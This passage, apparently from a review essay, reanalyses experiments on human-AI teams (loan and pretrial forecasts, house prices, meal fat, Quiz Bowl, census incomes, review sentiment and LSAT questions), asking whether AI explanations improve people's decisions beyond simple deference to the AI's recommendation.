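| Quiz Bowl | No figures | | | | |

In all seven rows with figures, the AI alone did better than the team. For Quiz Bowl, a trivia game, the table has no figures, only a remark that the AI outperforms top players.

Bansal and colleagues also write that explanations "did improve team accuracy" in these studies. The table can't establish this, because it compares the teams only with people who had no AI, and the 74.6% for hotel reviews comes from a group that saw no explanations. Only the original experiments can show what the explanations added.

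### Loans and house prices

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked Mechanical Turk workers to forecast whether borrowers would default on a loan, or whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. After exclusions, the loan experiment had 732 participants and the pretrial experiment had 1,156. Each participant read 40 short profiles and gave a probability for every one, in steps of ten percentage points.

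Green and Chen tested six conditions. One group had no help. A second saw only the model's risk score, making it a proper prediction-only condition. A third also saw a list of the features that had pushed the score notably up or down. The other three groups saw the score without an explanation. In one, the model's answer was already filled in on the form. In another, called Update, people made a forecast, saw the score, and forecast again. In the last, they learned the true outcome after each case.

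Every treatment, including the plain score, reliably beat working alone, except the one with feedback. The best results across both settings came from Update, which required people to think about the case before they saw the score and gave no explanation. Green and Chen found that under all conditions, including the one with the list of features, people could not judge how accurate they or the model were, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

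The table's 0.682 for loans needs some unpacking, and Bansal and colleagues do not name the treatment behind it. Green and Chen scored each forecast as 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 30% earns 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if not. They then rescaled the averages so that unaided people scored 0 and the model scored 1:

gain = (score with help − score alone) / (model's score − score alone).

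The rescaled scores don't show how good the predictions were in absolute terms. In the pretrial experiment, participants averaged 0.768 before rescaling, across all conditions, and the model scored 0.803. About 32% of the defendants in the sample were rearrested or missed court, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, better than the average participant.

The deference formula for yes-or-no answers doesn't cover forecasts like these, but there is a similar one. Let p be a person's own forecast and q the model's, and suppose the person always moves a fraction w of the way from p to q, regardless of the case. Expanding the squares gives

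score = (1 − w)·(score of p) + w·(score of q) + w(1 − w)(p − q)².

The last term is never negative, so someone who always moves halfway towards the model closes at least half of the gap, and usually more, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. People who moved two-thirds of the way every time, or somewhat less, could therefore achieve a gain of 0.682 without any idea of when the model was wrong. The same effect may help explain why Update succeeded, since people who have already made their own forecast can average it with the model's.

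The results were similar in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers predict house prices with the help of regression models. In the figures that Bansal and colleagues took from the study, people alone were off by $331,000 on average, the model by $200,000 and the two together by $232,000. Mixing two estimates in fixed proportions gives an average error no larger than the two average errors mixed in the same proportions. So if people had moved 76% of the way from their own estimate to the model's on every house, their average error would have been $232,000 or less.

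A black-box model gives people its prediction without showing how it works, so it serves as the prediction-only condition. According to Green and Chen's summary, people in the house-price study performed no better with simple models than with black boxes and failed to detect the algorithm's errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) add in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that participants said they were more confident in one model's predictions than another's but did not act accordingly. On these accounts, the $99,000 improvement came from the predictions, so the audit's summary is wrong for this row if it means that seeing how the model worked made people more accurate.

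### Judging the fat in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues' own experiment gives the best evidence in the table in favour of explanations. Mechanical Turk workers looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 18 of the 24. Of the 102 people in the final sample, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

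People scored 46% alone, 68% with the recommendation, and 74% with the recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation accounted for 22 points of the 28-point improvement and the explanation for the other six (p = 0.02), so the audit's summary is accurate for this study.

The six points are less certain than the p-value suggests. The test treated the 2,016 answers from the last two groups as independent observations, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, and one of those groups had only 19 people. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and found the same main results.

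Participants in the explanation group saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. One was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. The other was a set of four photographs of meals that it considered similar. Overall accuracy was about the same with both, but there was a large difference when the AI was wrong:

| | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
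|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 78% | 63% |
| Ingredient list | 81% | 48% |

These participants used some judgement in deferring to the AI. With the similar meals, they followed 78% of the right recommendations and only 37% of the wrong ones. They scored about 74%, whereas someone who agreed with the AI equally often but at random would have scored 59%, by the earlier formula for blind followers. In the hotel-review experiment, the same comparison attributes just over one percentage point to judgement.

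Blind deference also can't explain why people who saw the similar meals were right more often when the AI was wrong (63%) than unaided people were on the photographs in general (46%). Following a wrong recommendation should lower accuracy. The explanation probably exposed the mistake. In one example, the meal was churros with chocolate, and the AI's "similar" meals were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who noticed the mismatch could give the opposite answer without knowing the fat content of churros.

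The study made the AI's errors unusually easy to spot. The simulated AI went wrong by misrecognising the food, and the explanation showed the misrecognition in pictures that anyone could check. A real model can highlight sensible words and still reach the wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues also don't report how often the recommendation-only group accepted wrong advice, so the most important comparison, with that group, covers only overall accuracy. People without explanations may have been nearly as good at spotting errors and just followed less of the good advice.

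The experiment does establish that one explanation can be much better than another at exposing errors, and that people may prefer the worse one. Most participants trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more (65%), found it more helpful (68%) and preferred it overall (63%). Yet with the lists they caught only 48% of its mistakes, hardly better than unaided people scored. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted the recommendation because checking a list took more effort than looking at photographs.

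Another experiment gave some support for this. Its 183 participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, which forced them to study the explanation. They rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, and most trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Researchers often test explanations with prediction tasks like this one, and here the result would have suggested the opposite of what people preferred when making real decisions.

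The team also came very close to complementary performance. With the similar meals, participants overrode a wrong recommendation on about 15.8% of all questions and a correct one on about 16.5%. They would have beaten the AI if they had rejected slightly fewer correct recommendations.

### Quiz Bowl

In Quiz Bowl, players hear a question one word at a time, hardest clues first, and can interrupt when they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong interruption loses five. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave players a computer teammate that searches Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the words so far and offers the subject of that match as its guess.

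The screen could show the ten best guesses with their scores, passages from the matching documents, and highlights on the matching words. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched each of these on or off at random, which gave eight combinations, including one with no help. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quiz Bowl enthusiasts, who competed against one another, and 600 from 30 Mechanical Turk workers, who played alone. They used a regression to separate the effect of each display from the player's skill, the difficulty of the question, and how much of it the player had heard.

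The highlights and the passages both improved accuracy. Highlights helped the enthusiasts most, and passages helped the novices most. Enthusiasts gained more from seeing both together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read.

These effects compare each display with no help, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanation. The guess list alone is the closest to a prediction-only condition, but it includes scores, which makes it more like the tougher baseline that Bansal and colleagues used. The passages may help simply by giving away the answer, in which case they act as recommendations as well as explanations. One question described an essay by someone who refused to pay a poll tax, and the matching passage named Thoreau. Three enthusiasts who saw the passage answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without it did so until 72% of the question had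 gone by.

For novices, showing guesses and passages together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because both gave the same answer, although too much information on the screen could also explain it.

The clearest sign of deference was the timing of people's interruptions. Without help, novices waited much longer than enthusiasts. With help, novices interrupted at about the same point as enthusiasts, despite being less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the novices trusted the computer too much, whereas the enthusiasts could ignore its bad suggestions. The enthusiasts sometimes rejected good suggestions too. On a question about Copernicus, three of them overruled the computer's correct guess and got the answer wrong. The passage strongly supported the guess but contained a confusing "not". Feng and Boyd-Graber treat this as a case where the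 explanation failed to convince.

The claim that the AI alone would have done better has little support for this study. The remark in the audit table is based on a comment that systems of this type have defeated top trivia players, not on a score on the 160 questions in the experiment. This AI also could not have played alone, because it only produced guesses and the human decided when to interrupt, which is a large part of the game. Measuring AI-alone performance would have required adding a rule for when to answer, and the result would have depended on that rule.

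When the comparison is with a recommendation alone, the audit's summary holds for the meals and for the heatmap in the first hotel-review study. The blood-oxygen experiment can't be used to test this, and the Quiz Bowl figures allow only a rough test. In the loan and pretrial experiments, people did best with no explanation, and in the house-price study, people's predictions were no better when they could see how the model worked.

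### Is beating both partners a fair standard?

Bansal and colleagues mention one possible exception to the pattern, Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 study of book recommendations. They think it probably did achieve complementary performance, but it did not compare the explanations with anything simpler, such as the book's title or the system's predicted rating. The task is also unusual because the system predicts what a reader will like. Unlike an amateur judging hotel reviews, the reader has information about the right answer that no model has.

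Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it made better decisions than the AI alone. But using the AI alone is often not an option. No hospital would let Prescience run an anaesthetic by itself. If a doctor has to make the decision, the rise in the doctor's AUC from 0.66 to 0.78 matters to the patient, and Prescience's own AUC of 0.81 does not. On this view, augmentation is the right standard, and nearly every study in the table meets it.

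Green and Chen propose three principles for decisions made with an algorithm. The first, on accuracy, requires only that people predict better with the algorithm than without it. They also give reasons for keeping a person involved even when the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithms can't reflect on their own reasoning or adapt to unusual cases, and a just procedure must produce decisions that are fair and open to correction as well as accurate.

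Bansal and colleagues accept that the law or ethics may require a person to be involved, but they think this makes deference more worrying. They call the arrangement "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught" if explanations merely reassure doctors, making them more likely to agree with the computer whether or not it is right. A doctor who becomes more accurate by agreeing with everything has stopped checking the computer, even though the law still treats the decision as the doctor's.

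Almost every treatment in Green and Chen's experiment satisfied their first principle, so the experiment was a success by the standard of augmentation. But no treatment satisfied the second, which says that people should be able to judge the algorithm's accuracy and adjust their reliance accordingly. The participants were therefore no use as a check on the model.

The case for augmentation supports showing people the recommendation, but doesn't by itself support adding an explanation. If the aim is to bring doctors' predictions closer to Prescience's, the coloured factors have to do this better than the score alone, or than a form with the system's answer already filled in. A hospital that only wanted agreement could also tell its staff how accurate the system is.

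Complementary performance is also a poor test of whether people catch errors. With numerical forecasts, people can achieve it by averaging their own estimate with the model's, without recognising a mistake. Conversely, the participants who saw similar meals rejected nearly two-thirds of the AI's wrong recommendations but still finished about a point behind it. Separate figures for right and wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation, would distinguish these cases. Of the studies here, only the 2019 hotel-review experiment published them.

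## Predicting incomes: the first statement of the criticism

The income figures in the audit table come from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), which made the audit's main criticism more than a year before the audit did. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy discussed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided readers 51%. They argued that when the gap is that wide, any feature that makes the AI's advantage apparent could make people more willing to accept its answers, which "by default would improve the decision outcome". They added that every feature Lai and Tan tested had raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels, and took this as evidence that the features did not help people choose which labels to accept.

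The first point is sound and puts the arithmetic of deference into words. The second is a little too strong, because a feature can raise both acceptance rates but raise one more than the other, and readers who learned the AI's true accuracy accepted right labels significantly more often than wrong ones. For the heatmap, Lai and Tan's figures give no good reason to disagree with Zhang and colleagues.

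This appears to be the earliest published statement of the criticism. Lai and Tan had linked agreement to accuracy themselves, but did not take this as a reason to doubt that explanations helped. Green and Chen noted in November 2019 that people advised by an algorithm still did worse than the algorithm, and left open whether poor interfaces or lack of training was the cause. In June 2020, Carton, Mei and Resnick objected to both the hotel-review and the house-price studies on the same grounds in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They had collected their data in August 2018, so they may have spotted the problem first.

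Carton and colleagues used a model less accurate than its users, so that deferring to it would not improve their accuracy. Participants estimated what share of people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. People alone were right 54.4% of the time and the model 37.5%. When participants saw the model's predictions, their agreement with it rose from 43.2% to 53.5%, and their accuracy fell to 52.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Highlighting the toxic passages as well had almost no further effect.

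### The task

Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the AI to be about equally good at predicting incomes. Their participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, judged whether a person in 1994 US census data had earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes such as age, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The model used the same eight attributes and was trained on 70% of the 48,842 records.

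Crowd workers know little about this task, so the researchers gave them some of what the model had learned. They showed beside each attribute how many people out of ten with the same value earned over $50,000. The number was 5 for executives and managers and 2 for people working 40 hours a week. Participants still had to combine the eight numbers, which is harder than it looks because most people in the data earned less than $50,000, so even a 4 can count in favour of a high income.

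They also practised on 20 profiles, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each, and then learned how they and the AI had scored on the last ten. In the test, they judged 40 profiles in a sequential design and saw the right answer after each one. They were paid $3, plus 5 cents for each correct final answer, and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

The model scored 84% on its own test set but only 75% on the profiles in the experiment, because the researchers included more cases where it was unsure. They divided its confidence scores, which run from 50% to 100% on a yes-or-no question, into five equal bands and drew eight profiles from each band for every participant. If the scores are accurate, the model should be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band and 95% in the highest, with an average of 75% across all five. People's own first answers were right 65% of the time.

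### What confidence scores did

The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Half saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand each case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a partial model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and knew that they had information the AI did not.

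Zhang and colleagues measured trust mainly by the switch rate. In the blind conditions they used the share of all cases that people handed over. Showing the score raised switching overall (p = 0.035), but the effect depended heavily on how sure the AI was (p < 0.001):

| AI's confidence | Expected AI accuracy | Switching with the score, compared with no score |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | Apparently a little lower |
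| 60–80% | 65–75% | About the same |
| 80–100% | 85–95% | Significantly higher |

Without the score, people switched about equally often in every band, so they had not worked out for themselves when the AI was likely to be right. The score also widened the difference in agreement between high-confidence and low-confidence cases (p = 0.005). Neither seeing the prediction nor knowing that the AI lacked an attribute measurably changed how often people switched.

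This is better trust calibration by the researchers' definition, because people trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Assuming practice earned nothing, the average bonus of $1.16 implies that about 70% of final answers were correct, which is halfway between people's own accuracy and the AI's.

### Why better-calibrated trust did not raise accuracy

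Zhang and colleagues had expected a person and the AI together to beat the AI alone on cases where the AI had low confidence, because people could fall back on their own judgement. But people were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, although the difference was smaller at low confidence.

The AI was more accurate than the participants even when its confidence was only 55%, so they could not expect to gain accuracy by distrusting it on the basis of its confidence alone. Participants who saw a low score and kept their own answer were showing well-calibrated trust, but doing so made them less accurate on average.

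In the top two bands, the extra switching should have raised accuracy only slightly. If the AI was 15 points more accurate than people there and the score raised switching by 20 points, accuracy would rise by 3 points in those bands and by 1.2 points over the whole test. Zhang and colleagues observe that people and the AI seldom disagreed on these easier cases, which left few opportunities to switch.

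Green and Chen had found the opposite combination. Accuracy rose, although people did not rely on the model more when it performed better. Either outcome can occur without the other because trust calibration concerns only how reliable the AI is, whereas a good decision also depends on how reliable the person is on the same case. Calibrated trust can make the pair more accurate than the AI alone only if the person does better than the AI on some recognisable cases.

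Zhang and colleagues suspected that there were no cases where only the person was right, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. They describe the two as having aligned "error boundaries". The accuracy figures do support shared difficulty, but people and the AI can find the same cases hard without making the same mistakes. Suppose that in the lowest band people are right half of the time, the AI is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would then disagree on 50% of the cases in that band, and only the person would be right on 22.5%. That would leave many cases where a good explanation could help. Average accuracy in each band can't show whether such cases were missing or whether people couldn't recognise them. Bansal and colleagues later examined this question item by item on three other tasks.

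The partial model was meant to let people contribute knowledge that the AI lacked. But the model scored 83% without marital status and 84% with it, so the attribute added very little to the other seven. The experiment hardly tested what would happen if people knew something important that the AI did not.

### What explanations did

In principle, a local explanation could show people when the AI is unsure, as a confidence score does. Participants in the second experiment saw a bar for each attribute, orange if it pushed the prediction towards a high income and blue if it pushed towards a low one. When the AI is unsure, the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out, which ought to make people cautious.

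Nine new participants saw the AI's prediction with these bars. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw only the prediction and one that also saw a confidence score. The group with explanations switched about as often as the prediction-only group (p = 0.66), and about equally often at all levels of AI confidence. Only the group with confidence scores switched more often when the AI's confidence was higher. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.46), and if anything it was lower with explanations.

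Zhang and colleagues think the explanations looked too sensible. In two of their low-confidence examples, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, a reasonable argument that also appears in high-confidence predictions. A participant who checked whether the reasons made sense would have found nothing wrong, and would have had to add up the bars to notice that the AI's confidence was low. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a well-known earlier demonstration, where an explanation revealed that an image classifier was treating the snow behind a husky as evidence of a wolf. That classifier was following an obviously bad rule, whereas the income model's rules were mostly fine and some people's incomes were just hard to predict.

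This experiment supports the criticism of the early studies better than it supports the deference account as a whole. Explanations brought no gain when the AI's advantage was smaller, which fits the criticism. But under the deference account, explanations should also make people agree with the AI more, and here they did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the hotel-review experiment may have signalled the system's superior ability. Their own participants had less need of that signal, because they had already seen the AI's record in practice and got feedback on every case. The hotel-review readers who saw the heatmap had not been told how accurate the AI was.

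### How close the match was, and what 81 people can show

Bansal and colleagues consider people and the AI, ten points apart, borderline "comparable" at best. The 73% that they list for the team seems to be the score of the best group. (Their remark that explanations improved team accuracy in the audited studies does not fit this one, where explanations added nothing to the prediction.)

Deferring to the AI still raises accuracy when the gap is ten points, but much less than when it is 36. Raising blind switching from 30% to 60% adds 3 points of accuracy here, compared with 10.8 for the hotel reviews. Beating the AI is also more realistic. If human and AI errors are independent, someone who accepts 30% of the wrong advice would need to accept about 57% of the right advice to do better than the AI, compared with 89% for the hotel reviews. The stratified sampling probably helped narrow the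 gap, since the AI's lead over people was smallest on the uncertain cases that the researchers added.

The small size of the groups is a bigger problem. A person's score on 40 profiles varies by about seven points through luck alone. A comparison of two groups of nine would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about nine points or more. Nine points is three quarters of the gap between the AI and the participants in the second experiment, who scored 63% on their first answers. The comparison would probably have missed an improvement of three or four points from an explanation. The test of confidence scores had 36 people in each group, but it would probably also have missed any difference smaller than four or five points.

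Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. In the second experiment, the overall test for a difference in switching gave p = 0.028. Given that result and three groups of nine, a standard follow-up comparison of any two groups could not give a p-value below about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues report 0.011 for confidence scores compared with the prediction alone, and less than 0.001 for confidence scores compared with explanations, perhaps because the follow-up test counted each person's five bands as separate observations. The first experiment is better evidence that confidence scores improve calibration.

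A larger study later that year supports the finding that explanations added little. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used the same census data, with 50 people in each condition and short if-then rules as explanations. The AI was right about 84% of the time. People were more accurate with its prediction than without it (p < 0.01), but adding the explanation made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident.

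Alufaisan and colleagues ran the same experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The AI was right 69% of the time and people alone 64%, and neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference to people's accuracy. The deference formula would predict this, because even a person who sided with the AI in half of all disagreements would gain less than three points. Explanations didn't help people beat the AI either. Ten of the 50 people who saw only its predictions scored higher than it did, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. In the income experiment, one person in 100 scored higher than the AI.

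In the income task, people with explanations were more accurate than people working alone (p < 0.001). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw only the model's predictions, they could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

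## Matching the AI's accuracy to the users': reviews and law-school questions

Zhang and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap to ten points, so their participants could still gain by deferring to the AI. Bansal and colleagues tried to remove the gap. When people and the AI are equally accurate, indiscriminate deference doesn't raise accuracy on average, so an explanation can help only by improving people's judgement. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that a team can outperform both partners even when one is much weaker, provided that they make different mistakes. But they reasoned that explanations that failed to help equal partners would be even less likely to help unequal ones.

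The beer reviews were one of three tasks, which had 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers in total. In the second, people labelled Amazon book reviews in the same way. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions with four options, taken from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

### How the researchers matched the accuracies

The researchers ran pilot studies with 50 workers per task to measure how accurate people were on their own, then picked items on which the AI would be about as accurate. For the reviews, the AI was a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to recognise positive and negative reviews. For the LSAT, it was another version, trained on logic questions from standardised exams.

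| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, in the pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone, on the chosen items | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Number of items | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Items the AI got wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |

There were fewer LSAT questions because each took about a minute to answer, compared with about 17 seconds for a review.

The match was approximate. In the main experiment, people working alone scored 82% on the beer reviews, two points below the AI. According to the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, they scored 88% on the book reviews, four points above the AI. Someone who indiscriminately sided with the AI in half of all disagreements about books would therefore have lost two points.

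### What each group saw

In each task, one group worked without the AI. The other groups saw the AI's recommended answer and its confidence score. RoBERTa's raw scores did not reliably reflect how often it was right, so the researchers first corrected them using separate data. The confidence-only group saw just the recommendation and score, and serves as the baseline for judging the explanations.

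The simplest explanation covered only the AI's top answer, using highlighted words in the review tasks. A second version covered the top two answers, so when the AI predicted "positive", readers also saw the most negative words highlighted in another colour.

The researchers had tried both versions in a pilot on beer reviews, using a simpler model and 50 workers per group. Explaining the top answer made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explaining the top two answers weakened both effects, presumably because people had to consider the alternative. This gave the researchers the idea of an adaptive explanation, which covers only the top answer when the AI is confident and both answers when it is not. In the review tasks, the cutoff was the AI's median confidence, about 89%.

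Some pilot participants had complained that the highlights made little sense. To find out whether better highlights would help, the researchers added a group that saw adaptive highlights chosen by a person. One of the researchers read the reviews and picked a short, convincing phrase for each side.

All the LSAT explanations came from people too, because the researchers found no software that could write usable ones. For the right answers, one researcher cut the preparation book's reasons to two sentences at most. For the wrong answers, the researchers made up supporting arguments in the same style. These explanations therefore don't show how the model reached its answer. The LSAT task tests what happens when a recommendation comes with a decent argument, even if the recommendation is wrong.

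Workers in all three tasks got feedback after every item. Copying the AI could not earn a bonus on the reviews, but it could on the LSAT questions, which paid $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. A worker who always copied the AI would have reached the second level, and only the top bonus required beating it.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

On the beer reviews, the confidence-only group scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. The group that also saw explanations of the top answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). On the book reviews, the confidence-only group did 2.2% better than people alone in relative terms, which puts its score at about 90%. On the LSAT, the relative improvement was 20.1%, or 12 to 14 points if people alone scored between 60% and 70%.

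In all three tasks, every group that saw the AI's recommendations achieved complementary performance, which had not happened in any of the studies with figures in the audit table. But no explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. Fok and Weld, who both worked on this experiment, later wrote that most papers on the subject report similar findings about explanations.

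The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues gives an idea of how the explanation groups compared in the review tasks. It sets each group against the same benchmark, so subtracting one comparison from another shows roughly how far each explanation group was from the confidence-only group:

| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Top two answers | −1.9 | +0.3 |
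| Adaptive | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Adaptive, phrases chosen by a person | +0.3 | +0.3 |

These differences are small and go in both directions. For the beer reviews, the published averages and spreads imply that the effect of explaining the top answer was somewhere between a 2.6-point loss and a 0.6-point gain. In an experiment this large, an effect like the heatmap's 10.6 points in the hotel-review experiment, or even the six points that explanations added in the meal experiment, would have been hard to miss.

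Deference can't account for the confidence-only group's success. Someone who always copied the AI on the beer reviews would have gained two points over working alone, but this group gained seven, so at least five points must have come from something better than blind agreement.

The confidence score alone may explain this result. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews above the cutoff and on 18 of the 25 below it. Someone who accepted its answers above the cutoff and judged the rest alone, with people's usual accuracy of 82%, would score 89%, the same as the confidence-only group. The exact match is probably luck, since people may be less accurate than usual on reviews where the AI has low confidence, and few participants described following such a rule. Still, the rule could have produced complementary performance without any insight into why the AI gave its answers.

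### Why the book reviews left less to gain

For each item, Bansal and colleagues compared the share of unaided people who got it right with whether the AI did. The beer and LSAT tasks had a good number of items that people struggled with and the AI got right, but the book task had few. The researchers wrote that the AI's mistakes on books overlapped much more with people's. They concluded that a person and an AI with equal accuracy also need to make their mistakes on different items to be good partners.

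The data from Berger and colleagues make it possible to put numbers on this for the reviews. An unaided person and the AI disagreed on about 30% of the beer reviews and 22% of the book reviews. When there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right in every disagreement. With d as the disagreement rate,

share both get wrong = [(1 − h) + (1 − a) − d] / 2,

and the other shares follow from the two accuracies:

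| | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
| Only the AI right (b) | 16% | 9% |
| Only the person right (c) | 14% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 3% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 1.9% |

People and the AI shared more mistakes on the book reviews than independent errors would produce, and fewer on the beer reviews. But if errors on the book reviews had been independent, the share where the AI was right and people were wrong would have risen only from 9% to about 10%. The AI could help less there mainly because people were already right 88% of the time.

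The confidence-only group gained about two of the nine points the AI could have added on books, and seven of the 16 on beers. Participants seem to have noticed the difference. When the researchers asked how they had used the AI, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task. One worker in the book task took Marvin's advice for a few rounds, got two answers wrong and went back to reading every review carefully. A worker in the beer task got several answers wrong alone and decided to follow Marvin every time.

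### When the AI was wrong

When an AI is only as accurate as its users, average accuracy would stay the same whether explanations had no effect or made people defer to the AI more. To distinguish these cases, Bansal and colleagues looked separately at the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations increased deference.

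The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its top answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The abstract omits this and states that explanations "increased the chance that humans will accept the AI's recommendation, regardless of its correctness". The paper's conclusion is just as general, so anyone who reads only those parts will think that all three tasks gave the same result.

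Bansal and colleagues report the exception and suggest a possible reason. Most people working alone could see the AI's mistakes on books, so participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, despite the convincing effect of the explanations. This doesn't really explain the difference, because the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes, in the same order and with the same feedback, and had just as much chance to learn from them. Either the highlights helped readers notice that something was wrong, which is what explanations are supposed to do, or the 5% is noise.

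This result is quite possibly noise. Each person saw only eight wrong recommendations, and with about 90 people in each group, the comparison has a margin of error of at least five points either way. The small number of reviews is also a problem, and recruiting more people would not solve it, because they would all judge the same eight. If the highlights revealed the AI's mistake on just one review and raised readers' accuracy on it by 40 percentage points, the average over all eight would rise by five points.

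The evidence of harm has the same weakness. On the beer reviews, the group shown explanations scored a point lower overall. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, so if the explanations helped at all when it was right, they must have lowered scores by at least six points when it was wrong. That drop is substantial, but it is an average over eight reviews. It is more believable because the same pattern appeared in the pilot with a different model.

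The seven LSAT questions that the AI got wrong are weaker evidence about real AI explanations. A researcher wrote the arguments for the wrong answers and matched them in tone and length to the arguments for the right ones, so it is not very surprising that they persuaded some people. A model explaining its own mistake might be much less persuasive, or just as persuasive if it wrote well enough.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations brought no overall gain because people relied on the AI too much. The LSAT reanalysis by Guo and colleagues only partly supports this. People in every group sided with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but most of the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so making people generally more sceptical would not have helped much. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss from either source.

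Guo and colleagues probably overstate how much better the participants could have done, because their main method finds the ideal decisions and scores them on the same data. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

### What the adaptive explanations changed

The adaptive explanations changed how people treated the AI. Below the confidence cutoff, people who saw the case for both answers agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only the case for its own answer. On the beer reviews, the adaptive group did better than the top-answer group when the AI was wrong, and better than the top-two group when it was right. These effects were smaller in the other tasks, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly in any of them.

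Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that people still had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes, which are hard to spot. This can't have mattered much for the reviews, because the AI got only one of the 25 reviews above the cutoff wrong. Catching that mistake every time would have added two points at most.

Their second reason is more convincing. Below the cutoff, people had to reject the AI's answer and get the item right themselves. In the review tasks, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews below the cutoff. If the counter-argument had made people reject an extra tenth of its recommendations on these reviews at random, they would have lost 1.8 right answers on average and gained only 0.7. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with confidence scores.

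The adaptive format also gave people little new information beyond the counter-argument. It showed them whether the AI's confidence was above or below 89%, but the exact figure was already on the screen.

The phrases chosen by a person did no better than LIME's highlights, although people liked them more. Among those who saw them, 70% in the beer task and 65% in the book task called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% and 49% of the confidence-only groups. People had also preferred the less useful explanation in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

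The result was disappointing possibly because the person choosing the phrases was looking for convincing ones. Most reviews also contain a convincing phrase for the wrong side, and a reader who sees only the two phrases can't tell which one reflects the whole review. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that explanations should help people see when the AI's reasoning is sound and when to be suspicious, and that making them as persuasive as possible may be the wrong goal.

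### How participants said they used the AI

After the task, participants described in their own words what they had done with Marvin's information. The researchers sorted 409 of the answers into categories, and their counts give little sign of blind obedience:

| Approach | Participants |
|---|---|
| Started from the AI's answer, then read the item | 190 (47%) |
| Decided first, then checked against the AI | 102 (25%) |
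| Mostly ignored the AI | 90 (22%) |
| Mostly followed the AI | 23 (6%) |

People may not notice that they are deferring to the AI, or may not want to admit it to the researchers paying them. The largest group is also the most exposed to unnoticed influence, because someone who knows the AI's answer before reading a review may interpret the review as support for that answer.

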